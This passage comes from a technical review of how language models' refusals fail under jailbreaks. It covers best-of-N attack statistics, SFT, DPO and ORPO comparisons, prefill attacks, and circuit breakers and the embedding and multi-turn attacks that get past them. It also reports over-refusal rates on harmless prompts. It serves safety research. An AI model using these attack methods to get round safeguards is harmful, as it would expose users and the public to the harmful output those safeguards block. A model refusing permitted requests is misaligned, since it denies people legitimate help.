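The barrier α belongs to the request, η is an extra barrier that varies randomly with each altered version of the request, and T is the sampling temperature. The formula is capped at 1. Separating α from η makes sense because Hughes and colleagues found that an altered text prompt that worked once worked again only about 30% of the time. Biroli used five numbers to describe how the barriers vary across requests and fitted them to open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

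Each request has an effective barrier E, the negative logarithm of its p averaged over altered versions. Biroli found that E follows a bell curve across requests. Very small values of p are then rarer than under any power law, so the exponent can't stay constant and should rise slowly as N grows.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the local exponent, meaning the slope of the unbroken share on a log-log plot, rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000 under the stricter of two automated judges. The trap model predicted 0.13 and 0.63, while a power law that Biroli fitted to the first 100 attempts implied slopes of no more than 0.28. Under both judges, the trap model also used those 100 attempts to predict results for up to 10,000 more accurately than a Beta distribution did. This is good evidence against a constant exponent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though the experiments mostly added random noise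 to the model's internal representation of the prompt, and Biroli tested text-level changes on only one model.

The average curve eventually turns exponential because any finite set of requests has a hardest one. Once repeated attempts have succeeded on the others, the average follows that request's curve, which is exponential. Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and found that each subset's curve turned exponential when its hardest request came to dominate the average, and that this happened later in larger subsets. A test set with more requests would therefore have shown the power-law-like part for longer.

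This doesn't refute Halder and colleagues' theorem, which concerns an idealized population of requests. But a stronger attack also raises p for the hardest request in a finite test set, which would make the curve turn exponential even if the wider population contained requests that were almost perfectly safe. Telling the two explanations apart requires repeating the measurement with more requests.

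Judging errors can produce the same turn. A person checked 500 answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and found that only 14% of the answers the main judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge (after weighting for how common each kind of verdict was). On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of 97 answers flagged by the main judge alone were harmful. The main judge's false alarms had given every request a minimum apparent p, which is the condition under which the curve ends exponentially. With the main judge, the hardest request took roughly 100 attempts to get an answer judged harmful. With the stricter judge, the fitted model estimates that it would take about 20,000.

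### What training did to the spread

The fitted barriers also show how the requests differ, which is more directly relevant to training. In the table below, typical p is e^(−E) at the average barrier, and the other column covers requests whose barriers are within one standard deviation of that average. These figures come from the main judge, so they overstate real harm.

| Model | Typical p per attempt | Range within one standard deviation |
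|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 49% | 35–67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.2% | 0.2–7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 4.8% | 2.4–10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.4% | 1.0–42% |

The two Qwen models were tested with the same amount of noise, so they make a reasonable before-and-after comparison. Post-training cut the typical success probability about fortyfold and made it vary far more between requests. This wider spread stretches the average curve over more attempts, so failure would look more gradual on a logarithmic scale even though each request still follows the same 22-fold curve.

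Biroli points out that Llama's developers used DPO and Gemma's used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, and that the two models resist the attack differently. The barriers are similar across requests to Gemma but vary widely across requests to Llama. The paper leaves open whether the training methods caused this difference. The two model families differ in too many other ways to tell, and the experiments used a different amount of noise for each.

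### Did circuit breakers change the slope?

The fitted curves suggest that circuit breakers changed the slope somewhat, and not only the level.

The evidence for this is weak. In a comment under the LessWrong post announcing *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes writes that circuit breaking "changes the exponent a bit" compared with Llama 3. He compares two plotted lines and gives no fitted values or margins of error. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that Llama 3's curve does not follow a power law, so it has no single exponent to compare with. The attack failed on 48% of the requests to the circuit-breaker model, so that model's smallest values of p, which determine the exponent, are mostly unknown.

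A separate result from Hughes and colleagues gives the idea some support. They ranked the requests by how many attempts each took to break. The rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8, but the circuit-breaker model's ranking correlated with the others at only 0.3 to 0.5. If circuit breakers had made every request harder to break by the same factor, the order should have stayed about the same. They seem to have changed which requests were hard, which could alter the slope.

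### What a claim of abrupt failure needs

To show that refusals fail abruptly, an experimenter has to report success for each request separately. For an attack of adjustable strength, this means running every request at every strength and publishing the spread of thresholds. For repeated attempts, it means publishing the number of successes and tries for each request. Stopping at the first success saves money but loses most of the information about p, the request's chance of success on each try. A request with no successes shouldn't count as p = 0, since zero successes in 10,000 tries is compatible with a p of about 3 in 10,000. Hughes and colleagues found that treating such requests as impossible to break made their forecasts too low. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution in which these requests have some unknown p below the detection limit. In their simulations, this cut the relative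 error in the estimated exponent about tenfold.

The attack strengths also have to be close enough together that several fall within the rise in success rate. When Biroli was choosing a noise level for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the median request's success rate per attempt was 0% at one level and 18% at a level only 31% higher. A tester who doubled the noise at each step would have seen a jump without learning how wide a range of noise levels it covered.

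The number of requests limits how precisely anyone can locate the start and end of the rise. With 100 requests, an observed success rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so the point where the curve crosses 10% can be badly off. Small sets also contain few of the very resistant requests that determine the end of a curve for repeated attempts. An easy check is to recompute the curve on random halves of the test set. If the final bend comes after fewer attempts in the halves than in the full set, the hardest requests in the sample are probably causing the bend.

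## Imitation, preference and reasoning-based training compared on similar data

Most of the comparisons so far involve finished models, which differ in many ways besides how they learned to refuse. Training the same starting model in several ways gives a cleaner test. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, then examined what each kind of training had changed inside the models.

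### Three ways to train the same model

One version of each model learned to imitate safe answers through ordinary SFT. Another learned to imitate answers that begin with a short explanation, written by GPT-4o, of why the request is safe or harmful. The paper calls this reasoning-augmented SFT. The last version learned from pairs of safe and harmful answers through odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024.

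ORPO compares odds. Let P(y|x) be the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so that long and short answers are comparable, and let odds(y|x) = P/(1 − P). The loss is

$$L_{ORPO} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(y_w|x) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w|x)}{\text{odds}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer y_w, averaged over its tokens. The second shrinks as the preferred answer's odds rise relative to those of the rejected answer y_l. Unlike DPO, ORPO needs no frozen reference model.

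Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which makes their ORPO mostly imitation. If the model gives both answers a typical token probability of 0.5, the gradient of the loss pushes the refusal's log probability up with a strength of 1.1, of which 1 comes from the SFT term, and pushes the harmful reply's down with a strength of 0.1. If the harmful reply's typical token probability is 0.9 instead, the push against it grows to 0.9. So ORPO teaches refusals much as SFT does, and adds pressure against the harmful replies that the model is most likely to write.

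The researchers trained both SFT versions on 16,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers to risky questions. ORPO needs two answers to each prompt, so they matched those 4,000 prompts with the full BeaverTails dataset and got 11,179 pairs. They trained every version for three passes over its data.

### Fewer successful attacks under ORPO

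The researchers tested the models on 2,000 adversarially worded harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection and on 420 StrongREJECT prompts, some direct and others disguised with role play, simple encodings or similar methods. They used a safety classifier to assess the content of the answers. To measure over-refusal, they searched the answers to XSTest's safe prompts for refusal phrases.

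| Model and training | WildJailbreak attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, before training | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
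| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, before training | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success on both tests, although on StrongREJECT its lead over reasoning-based training in Qwen is within the margin of error. According to a summary in the paper's appendix, reasoning-based training reduced attack success the most, but the paper's own measurements contradict this. Greater caution can't explain ORPO's advantage over SFT, because every model's ORPO version also refused fewer harmless prompts than its SFT version. The comparison with reasoning-based training is more mixed, since Gemma's reasoning version refused almost no harmless prompts, while its ORPO version refused nearly a third.

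Training on reasoning helped a great deal on StrongREJECT but hardly at all on WildJailbreak. One of the paper's examples suggests why. When given a disguised request for political misinformation, the Llama version trained on reasoning wrote that the task was creative and therefore safe, and then complied.

The remaining weaknesses also depended on the starting model. After SFT, role play succeeded on 65% of requests to Llama. Qwen resisted role play better but was more vulnerable to encoded text, and one simple encoding still succeeded 18.3% of the time after ORPO. These figures are rough because there were only 60 requests per kind of attack.

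### How much of the gap comes from the data

Nguyen and colleagues describe the experiment as varying only the training objective, but the data varied too. Over three passes, each SFT version was trained on 60,000 examples, 12,000 of them about safety. Each ORPO version was trained on about 33,500 examples, all from the safety dataset, so its training included nearly three times as many risky questions and apparently no ordinary instructions. Running SFT on just the safe half of each of the 11,179 pairs would have shown how much of the gap came from the preference term, but the paper reports no such run.

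The simplest version of this objection doesn't fit all the results. The ORPO models were trained entirely on safety data, so they should have refused more harmless prompts than the SFT models, whose training data was 80% ordinary instructions, but they refused fewer. However, the preferred answers in the two datasets may also have differed in style, which affects phrase-based over-refusal scores.

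Data alone can produce a gap this large. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) applied SFT to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B twice, changing only the grammar of the harmful requests in the safety examples. When those requests were all commands, the most successful rewording got a harmful answer to 85% of test requests in at least one of ten tries, compared with 8% when the training requests came in varied grammatical forms. However, the varied data raised the success rate of plain commands from 0% to 23%. The 77-point improvement, made without changing the method, is larger than the WildJailbreak gaps between SFT and ORPO, which are 26 points for Llama, 41 for Gemma and 17 for Qwen, though those gaps come from single attempts.

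Chance could also explain some of the differences, because Nguyen and colleagues trained each version only once. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated the published SFT and DPO recipe for OLMo 2 1B on several base models, using random seeds that changed only the order of the examples. The resulting models broke on different jailbreaks. Gemma's 41-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but differences of a few points, such as those between the two SFT versions on WildJailbreak, could easily be.

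It is also doubtful that Qwen3-8B is a base model. The paper calls it a reasoning model, and the researchers switched its thinking mode on for one kind of training and off for the others, which suggests that it had already been post-trained. Its low StrongREJECT score before the researchers trained it also suggests this.

Finally, the attacks are of different types, with no common scale of strength. The experiment is good evidence that the three training packages gave different levels of resistance, but it doesn't give a degradation curve for any of them.

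### Where the trained models compute refusal

Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of each model that produce refusals. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced the activations of one layer or component with those from a harmless prompt, and measured how far the balance between refusing and complying tokens shifted. A score of 1 means that the replacement shifted the balance all the way to its value on the harmless prompt, and a score of 0 means that it had no effect. A negative score means that the component had been suppressing refusal.

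The most important layers were late ones in all three models. Within those layers, the researchers compared attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, with MLP blocks, which process each token's activations separately. In Llama after SFT, the strongest component was a single attention head that suppressed refusal, with a score of −0.33. The same head scored −0.20 after reasoning-based training and −0.15 after ORPO. One MLP block dominated in the reasoning version (+0.90), while the effect was spread over several MLP blocks after ORPO. In Gemma, many components had similar scores after both SFT and ORPO, between +0.24 and +0.47, while reasoning-based training produced a few uneven MLP effects. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated under every method.

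The refusal directions differed more consistently. In all three models, the directions after SFT and after ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after reasoning-based training. The similarity between SFT and ORPO fits ORPO's loss, which is close to SFT's when λ is small. But timing may explain part of the difference from reasoning-based training. In Gemma and Qwen, the reasoning-trained versions write an explanation before they refuse, so their activations at the end of the prompt may not yet contain a decision.

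The paper links concentrated refusal to vulnerability, which fits the results for Llama but not for Gemma. Gemma's SFT and ORPO versions both spread refusal evenly over many components, yet WildJailbreak attacks succeeded on 44.2% of requests to the SFT version and 3.4% of requests to the ORPO version. This measure of concentration therefore doesn't explain why ORPO made Gemma more resistant to these attacks than SFT did.

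### Steering at increasing strength

The paper's only graded experiment steers a model by adding a multiple α of the refusal direction to its activations as it runs. Most of these tests pushed the models toward refusal, so they measure how easily a defender can correct a model, not how it fails under attack. The table shows results for steering at the layers where the refusal direction was largest, which usually worked better than steering where patching had the most effect. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

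| Model and training | WildJailbreak success at α = 0, 10, 20 | MMLU accuracy at α = 0 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2%, 40.0%, 35.2% | 52.5%, 53.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 36.0%, 29.6%, 17.2% | 43.0%, 42.5% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.2%, 2.8%, 2.8% | 45.0%, 47.0% |
| Qwen, SFT | 32.8%, 15.6%, 5.6% | 59.0%, 30.0% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 32.4%, 28.4%, 30.8% | 64.5%, 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4%, 11.6%, 7.6% | 49.5%, 34.0% |

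Where attack success changed, it changed gradually. Each figure comes from one run over 250 prompts, so differences of less than about 6 points mean little. Qwen's SFT version became much safer but lost half its MMLU accuracy, which brought it close to the 25% expected from guessing. Llama lost capability abruptly. At α = 10, its MMLU accuracy had fallen from 35.5% to zero for the SFT version, from 28.5% to zero for the ORPO version, and from 31.5% to 4.0% for the reasoning version.

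The researchers steered two versions away from refusal, which is closer to an attack. In Gemma's ORPO version, over-refusal fell from 31.6% to 20.4% by α = −20, while attack success stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. In Qwen's SFT version, over-refusal fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, but attack success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. Neither version changed abruptly, at least up to that strength. The two tests used different models and layers, so we can't attribute the difference in results to the training method.

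Nguyen and colleagues wanted a model with three properties: refusal spread over many components, safety that a developer can strengthen by steering without losing capability, and behavior that small local edits can correct. They conclude that no method produced all three. Reasoning-based training allowed some correction in Gemma, but the explanations make every answer slower and more expensive. ORPO refused too many harmless requests. Steering single attention heads did little for either Gemma version they tested. In Llama it broke the output even at a strength of zero, which probably means the intervention itself was faulty.

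The paper calls this result a trilemma, which implies that gaining one property means losing another. The evidence supports the weaker claim that each of these nine models lacked at least one of the properties. The paper also applies its second criterion loosely. Gemma kept its MMLU accuracy under steering after all three kinds of training, which meets the criterion as stated, but the paper counts ORPO's over-refusal as failing it.

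### How DPO can suppress harmful answers without teaching refusal

ORPO's good results don't necessarily extend to other preference methods. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) compared SFT with DPO on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using prefills of 3 to 25 tokens. On Llama, the overall success rate of prefill attacks fell from 54.7% to 7.1% with SFT, but only to 21.0% with DPO. On Gemma, it fell from 34.6% to 1.0% with SFT and 6.0% with DPO. Without special training data, DPO models also tended to become more vulnerable as the prefill grew.

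The comparison gave SFT an advantage because its training data included refusals that follow the opening of a harmful answer, as in the recovery training described in section 2. Adding such examples to the DPO data made DPO-trained models considerably more resistant to prefills as well. DPO's disadvantage was specific to prefills. Automatically optimized strings succeeded 13.3% of the time against Llama after DPO and 14.3% after SFT, and neither method gave much protection against harmful requests spread over several turns.

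The DPO loss does explain why the method could be weak against prefills. As section 1 noted, the loss can fall without the refusal becoming any more probable. Learning can also nearly stop at that point, because the size of each update is proportional to

$$w = \frac{r_l^{\beta}}{r_w^{\beta}+r_l^{\beta}},$$

where r_w and r_l are the two probability ratios in the loss, for the refusal and the harmful reply. At the start both are 1, so w is one half. Suppose training then makes the harmful reply 22,000 times less likely and leaves the refusal exactly where it was. With β = 0.5, the value Zhao and colleagues used, w falls to about 0.007 and learning from that pair nearly stops. A reduction of that size sounds drastic, but a 100-token reply becomes 22,000 times less likely if the probability of each token falls by only about 10%.

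Prefills expose a further gap in DPO. It raises the probability of a refusal that starts immediately after the request, but its loss doesn't include the probability of a refusal that starts after ten harmful tokens. At that point, DPO only makes the next token of one particular harmful reply less likely, which makes other tokens more likely, including harmful ones. In an invented example, the model is ten tokens into a harmful answer and assigns 60% to the next word of the training reply, 35% to another harmful wording and 5% to a word that would begin a refusal. Lowering the first word's score until its probability is 30% raises the others in proportion, to about 61% and 9%, so the model is still 91% likely to continue harmfully.

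Measurements on the trained models are consistent with this account. After a harmful opening, DPO-trained models gave the tokens of a safe answer a lower probability than the original model did. DPO also changed the model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens, whereas SFT with harmful openings changed them more evenly. Zhao and colleagues' remedy combines that kind of SFT with a separate term that makes harmful replies less likely, so that progress on one objective no longer weakens learning on the other. The success rate of prefill attacks fell to 5.5% on Llama and 0.9% on Gemma. These rates are only slightly lower than with SFT alone, so most of the protection evidently came from training the model to refuse after a harmful opening.

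ORPO's SFT term keeps raising the likelihood of refusals in the same way, which may partly explain why ORPO did well in the newer comparison. But ordinary ORPO pairs also contain no refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer, and Nguyen and colleagues tested no prefills. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) offers indirect support for grouping ORPO with SFT. It trained three models to decline questions when an image doesn't contain enough information to answer them. In one test condition, SFT and ORPO raised refusal rates to between 83.9% and 94.9%, while DPO's rates on the three models were 31.1%, 40.4% and 88.7%. Those refusals were unrelated to harm, and every method produced some responses that mixed a refusal with an answer.

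Even on harmful requests, DPO can help against one attack and hurt against another. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), DPO on safety pairs cut the success rate of prompts rewritten by an attacking model from 68% to 28% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, but raised that of transferred optimized strings from 23% to 35%. On Vicuna-7B, DPO improved resistance to both. Zhao, Wang and colleagues attribute the poor generalization to overfitting, and one of their experiments supports this. Half of the training pairs produced a larger gap between preferred and rejected answers during training, yet models trained on that half did worse on safety tests.

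### Attacked requests that resemble safe ones

An older paper, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), compared SFT and DPO in a fully controlled setting. The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language whose inputs each paired a task with an object. Whether an input was unsafe depended on the combination, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" and harmful with "bomb". The researchers then used SFT, DPO or unlearning to teach the models to answer unsafe combinations with a special null token. Unlearning also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer.

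The researchers then subtracted each model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards. All three methods had made small changes that acted strongly on unsafe inputs and barely affected safe ones. As a result, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, which were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after SFT. Attacks were also harder to construct against the DPO and unlearning models. When the researchers scaled up SFT's weight change, the model became more robust without getting worse on safe inputs, so SFT had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

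Successful attacks moved the activations of harmful inputs closer to those of safe inputs, so the weight changes from safety training acted on them less. This effect grew with the strength of the attack. Against one DPO model, the weakest type of jailbreak succeeded 31.5% of the time and the strongest 97.2%. Jain and colleagues found a similar trend for attacks they could strengthen in steps by adding more optimized inputs. This gives a plausible mechanism for gradual failure inside the model, since a request's activations can move gradually from the harmful cluster to the safe one. The model's visible behavior could still change suddenly when they cross the boundary. However, the jailbreaks were ranked by strength solely on their success rates, and the jailbreak analysis covered only successful attempts.

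DPO's advantage over SFT here is compatible with its weakness under prefills. A refusal in the artificial language is a null token, so the experiment can't test whether a model would refuse after starting a harmful answer. A model may also still retain some sign of the harm when its clusters merge. In Klerings and colleagues' tests on real models, simple probes identified harmful requests with roughly 70% accuracy in every grammatical form, while attack success varied widely between forms.

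### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in open pipelines

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Tulu and OLMo models after each stage of training, so outsiders can test the stages separately. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used three attacks of up to ten steps each on versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 from four training stages. The final stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a different method from RLHF that scores answers by checks such as whether a mathematical result is correct.

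| Tulu 3 stage | Optimized strings | Prompts rewritten by another model | Stock jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After SFT | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The protection came from SFT, and the later stages removed part of it. Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured the attacker's effort in computing operations. With the templates, reaching 50% success took 52.4 trillion operations per prompt after SFT, 40.9 trillion after DPO and 25.7 trillion after reinforcement learning. The curves therefore moved toward weaker attacks. It is harder to tell whether they also became steeper, because neither the SFT nor the DPO model came near 90% within ten steps under any of the attacks. The judge was a small Llama model, and the base model's perfect scores suggest that this judge counted too many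 attacks as successful.

OLMo 3 7B shows a similar pattern on direct requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found that the base model answered 39.0% of one benchmark's requests unsafely, compared with 3.0% for the ordinary assistant after SFT. DPO raised the rate, and reinforcement learning brought it back down only to 3.9%. On a second benchmark, the rate was 4.8% after SFT and 9.8% at the end of training. The version trained to reason at length also became less safe during DPO. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) likewise finds that models in several families acquire most of their safety during instruction tuning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tracked a decline in refusals during DPO in small OLMo models.

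The experiments in which preference training made models safer used different training pairs, so this result does not necessarily contradict them. Nguyen and colleagues used pairs from a safety dataset. The DPO stages in Tulu and OLMo use broad collections of preferences that are only partly about safety, so much of the training rewards helpfulness. The effect of reinforcement learning depends just as heavily on what it rewards. Latif and colleagues tested OLMo models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the unsafe rate was 10.3% when the training task was following instructions, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general tasks. One can therefore infer little about a model's refusals from the use of DPO or RL without also knowing what the data rewarded.

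Internal evidence from OLMo is consistent with later training stages reusing what the model learned during SFT. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found a working refusal direction after SFT, and the directions at later stages were closely aligned with it. Removing the direction reduced refusals much more in the later models than in the SFT model, so the later models may depend on it more. The test used only 60 prompts, and the stages differ in data as well as method. In contrast, Klerings and colleagues found no clear trend across stages in another weakness, the gap between commands and other grammatical forms. The gap was already present after SFT in Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, and later widened or narrowed.

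None of these pipelines isolates the effect of RLHF with a reward for safety. Nguyen and colleagues left out online methods because they generate new data during training, so the training data would no longer have matched. The closest test is Ehghaghi and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3-4B with a version trained with reinforcement learning for safety. In that version, the success rate was lower for rewritten prompts (75%, compared with 98%), barely changed for templates (83%, compared with 86%), and higher for optimized strings (67%, compared with 36%).

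## Circuit breakers: strong results on familiar attacks and failures on others

Circuit breakers change the activations that produce a model's words, whereas SFT, DPO and ORPO change how likely the model is to write particular words. Zou and colleagues applied the method to two finished assistants, and it blocked nearly all the attacks they tried, including prefills. Later tests on the same models found attacks that it barely hindered. This difference may come from a gap in what the training covered, even though it looks like abrupt failure.

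### Turning harmful states away from their old direction

The method, called representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, and the retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound risky. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused well, so the researchers added refusals to its retain set to protect that behavior. They also put harmful answers into the circuit-breaker set without the requests that led to them, so the model has to react to the answer itself, as it would after an attack got past its refusal.

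During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model being changed. Let h be the frozen copy's activations at some layer and h′ those of the changing model. The loss on harmful text is

$$L_s = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of activations. It is 1 when they point the same way, as they do before training, and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum stops the training from pushing any further than that. On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two, which keeps ordinary activations where they were:

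$$L_r = \|h-h'\|_2.$$

At step t of T, the total loss is

$$L = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r.$$

For Llama-3, α was 10 and training lasted 150 steps. The weight on the loss that breaks harmful states therefore fell from 10 at the start to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on the loss that preserves ordinary states rose from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20, and training took 20 minutes on one processor.

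The harmful-text loss applies equally at every token of the harmful text, and it doesn't depend on a refusal or on how the answer starts. A prefill containing harmful text should therefore trigger the circuit breaker, even though it would get past an ordinary refusal. In one example, Llama-3's activations turned away from their original direction while the model was still processing a harmful prefill. The output after a circuit breaker fires is often gibberish, because the training doesn't give the model a replacement answer.

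### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested plain requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which they had used in training. The table shows attack success before and after the change.

| Attack | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
| Optimized strings | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| Prompts rewritten by another model | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
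| Prefill | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| Optimized input representation | 92.1% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 9.6% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |

Scores on a standard conversation test barely moved, and refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. A version of Mistral trained against optimized strings did slightly better than circuit breakers on those strings, failing on 7.8% of requests, but it failed on 46.9% of requests with a prefill. Circuit breakers clearly carried over to new attacks better than that kind of training did. However, the prefill was a single generic opening sentence, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to longer prefills.

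Part of the benefit may come from monitoring the whole answer. The researchers also left the original model unchanged and stopped it whenever a small classifier flagged its activations as harmful. Across five of the conditions, this cut Llama-3's average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. The attacks were not designed to evade the classifier, so the rate would probably be higher against attacks that were.

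In a side experiment, the researchers split the harmful training text into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model resisted attacks best within its own category, and its protection in other categories depended on how closely the test resembled the training text. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

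### Attacks on the input representation

A language model converts each input token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before the first layer. Someone with the weights can bypass the tokens and search directly for embeddings that make a harmful answer likely, even if no text would produce them. Zou and colleagues reported that this attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3.

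Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the attack on the same two models with a better search, and the success rates rose to 57.2% and 51.7%. They then sampled 20 answers during each attack and counted a request as broken if any of them was harmful. The rate by this measure was 100% for both models, but it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, which allowed only one answer per request.

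The attack also reached a 100% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat and two other models that had no circuit breakers, so its results at full strength can't be used to tell a protected model from an unprotected one. Circuit breakers might still force an attacker to search for longer, but showing this would require success rates at different levels of search effort, which the paper doesn't report.

The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on which classifier judges the answers. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) attacked the embeddings of Llama-3 on 41 harmful requests, using six settings for each and keeping the most harmful result. With circuit breakers, the attacks succeeded on 90.2% of requests according to the HarmBench classifier, which both earlier papers had used, but on only 29.3% according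 to StrongREJECT's. Without circuit breakers, the rates were 100% and 90.2%. HarmBench's classifier tends to judge an answer by its opening, and a model with circuit breakers may begin to comply and then produce nonsense. Some of the successes in the 2024 re-evaluation may have been such answers, although Schwinn and Geisler checked a random sample by hand and found only one false positive.

The results also depended on the attack's settings. As measured by HarmBench, no single setting succeeded on more than 54% of the requests, so the 90.2% came from different settings succeeding on different requests. As measured by StrongREJECT, circuit breakers failed on 2% of requests under one setting, while a rival defense failed on 20%. Under another setting, the rates were 12% for circuit breakers and 2% for the rival, so a test with only one setting could have put either defense ahead.

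Defenders of circuit breakers can reply that unlimited access to a model's internals is unrealistic for closed models, whose users can send only text. Zou and colleagues had already called the embedding attack "unrealistically strong", and Schwinn and Geisler agree that it matters mainly for open-weight models and is otherwise a sanity check. This is a good reply for a company that keeps its weights private, but it doesn't apply to attacks that can be carried out through a chat window.

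### Conversations that stay outside the marked region

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the Llama-3 model with an attack that spreads a harmful request over a conversation of harmless-looking questions. An attacking model made 20 attempts at each of ten requests, with at most ten turns and ten retries per attempt. It succeeded 54.2% of the time.

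Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast this with the 3.8% average in the original paper, but the two figures come from different requests and judges. The unmodified Llama-3 is a fairer comparison, with an attack success rate of 64.2% in the same test. Circuit breakers therefore reduced attack success by about a sixth here, compared with nine tenths in the single-turn tests. The change ranged from a fall of 48 percentage points on one request to a rise of 10 on another, though 20 attempts per request are too few to conclude much about any one request. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people do even better than automated attackers. Their testers, mostly working over several turns, had success rates 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than six automated attacks combined on three open defenses, including circuit breakers.

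To find out why the circuit breakers failed to trigger, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attack conversations by hand and examined the model's activations during the final, harmful answer. They first trained probes to distinguish single exchanges in the original circuit-breaker training set from those in the original retain set. The probes correctly classified 99.9% of tokens in held-out exchanges. The researchers then gave the model the same harmful answer with different amounts of the preceding conversation and counted how many of the answer's tokens the probes classified as harmful.

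When the model was given only the last question, the probes flagged many of the tokens in most of the conversations. Adding one earlier exchange usually cut the share of flagged tokens sharply. With the whole conversation included, the model's internal states for the answer were closer to those for ordinary text than to those for harmful text. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt version of the request, the share rose again, although the answer was identical. The training had marked a region of the model's internal states as harmful, but the conversation led to a harmful answer without entering that region, so the circuit breaker did not trigger.

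The number of turns itself doesn't seem to matter, since pasting the whole conversation into a single prompt gave nearly identical readings. Hiding the model's earlier replies made the final answer look more harmful in some conversations and hardly changed it in others, so both the replies and the user's questions affect the readings.

Five conversations are a small sample, and a probe trained on single exchanges may be reacting to other differences between long conversations and its training data. Either way, the circuit breakers were trained on the same kind of exchanges, so they could be missing the harm for the same reason.

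### A steep curve or a gap in coverage?

The multi-turn result compares two kinds of attack, one that resembles the training data and one that doesn't. The two share no common scale of strength, so the result doesn't show an abrupt failure in the sense of section 1.

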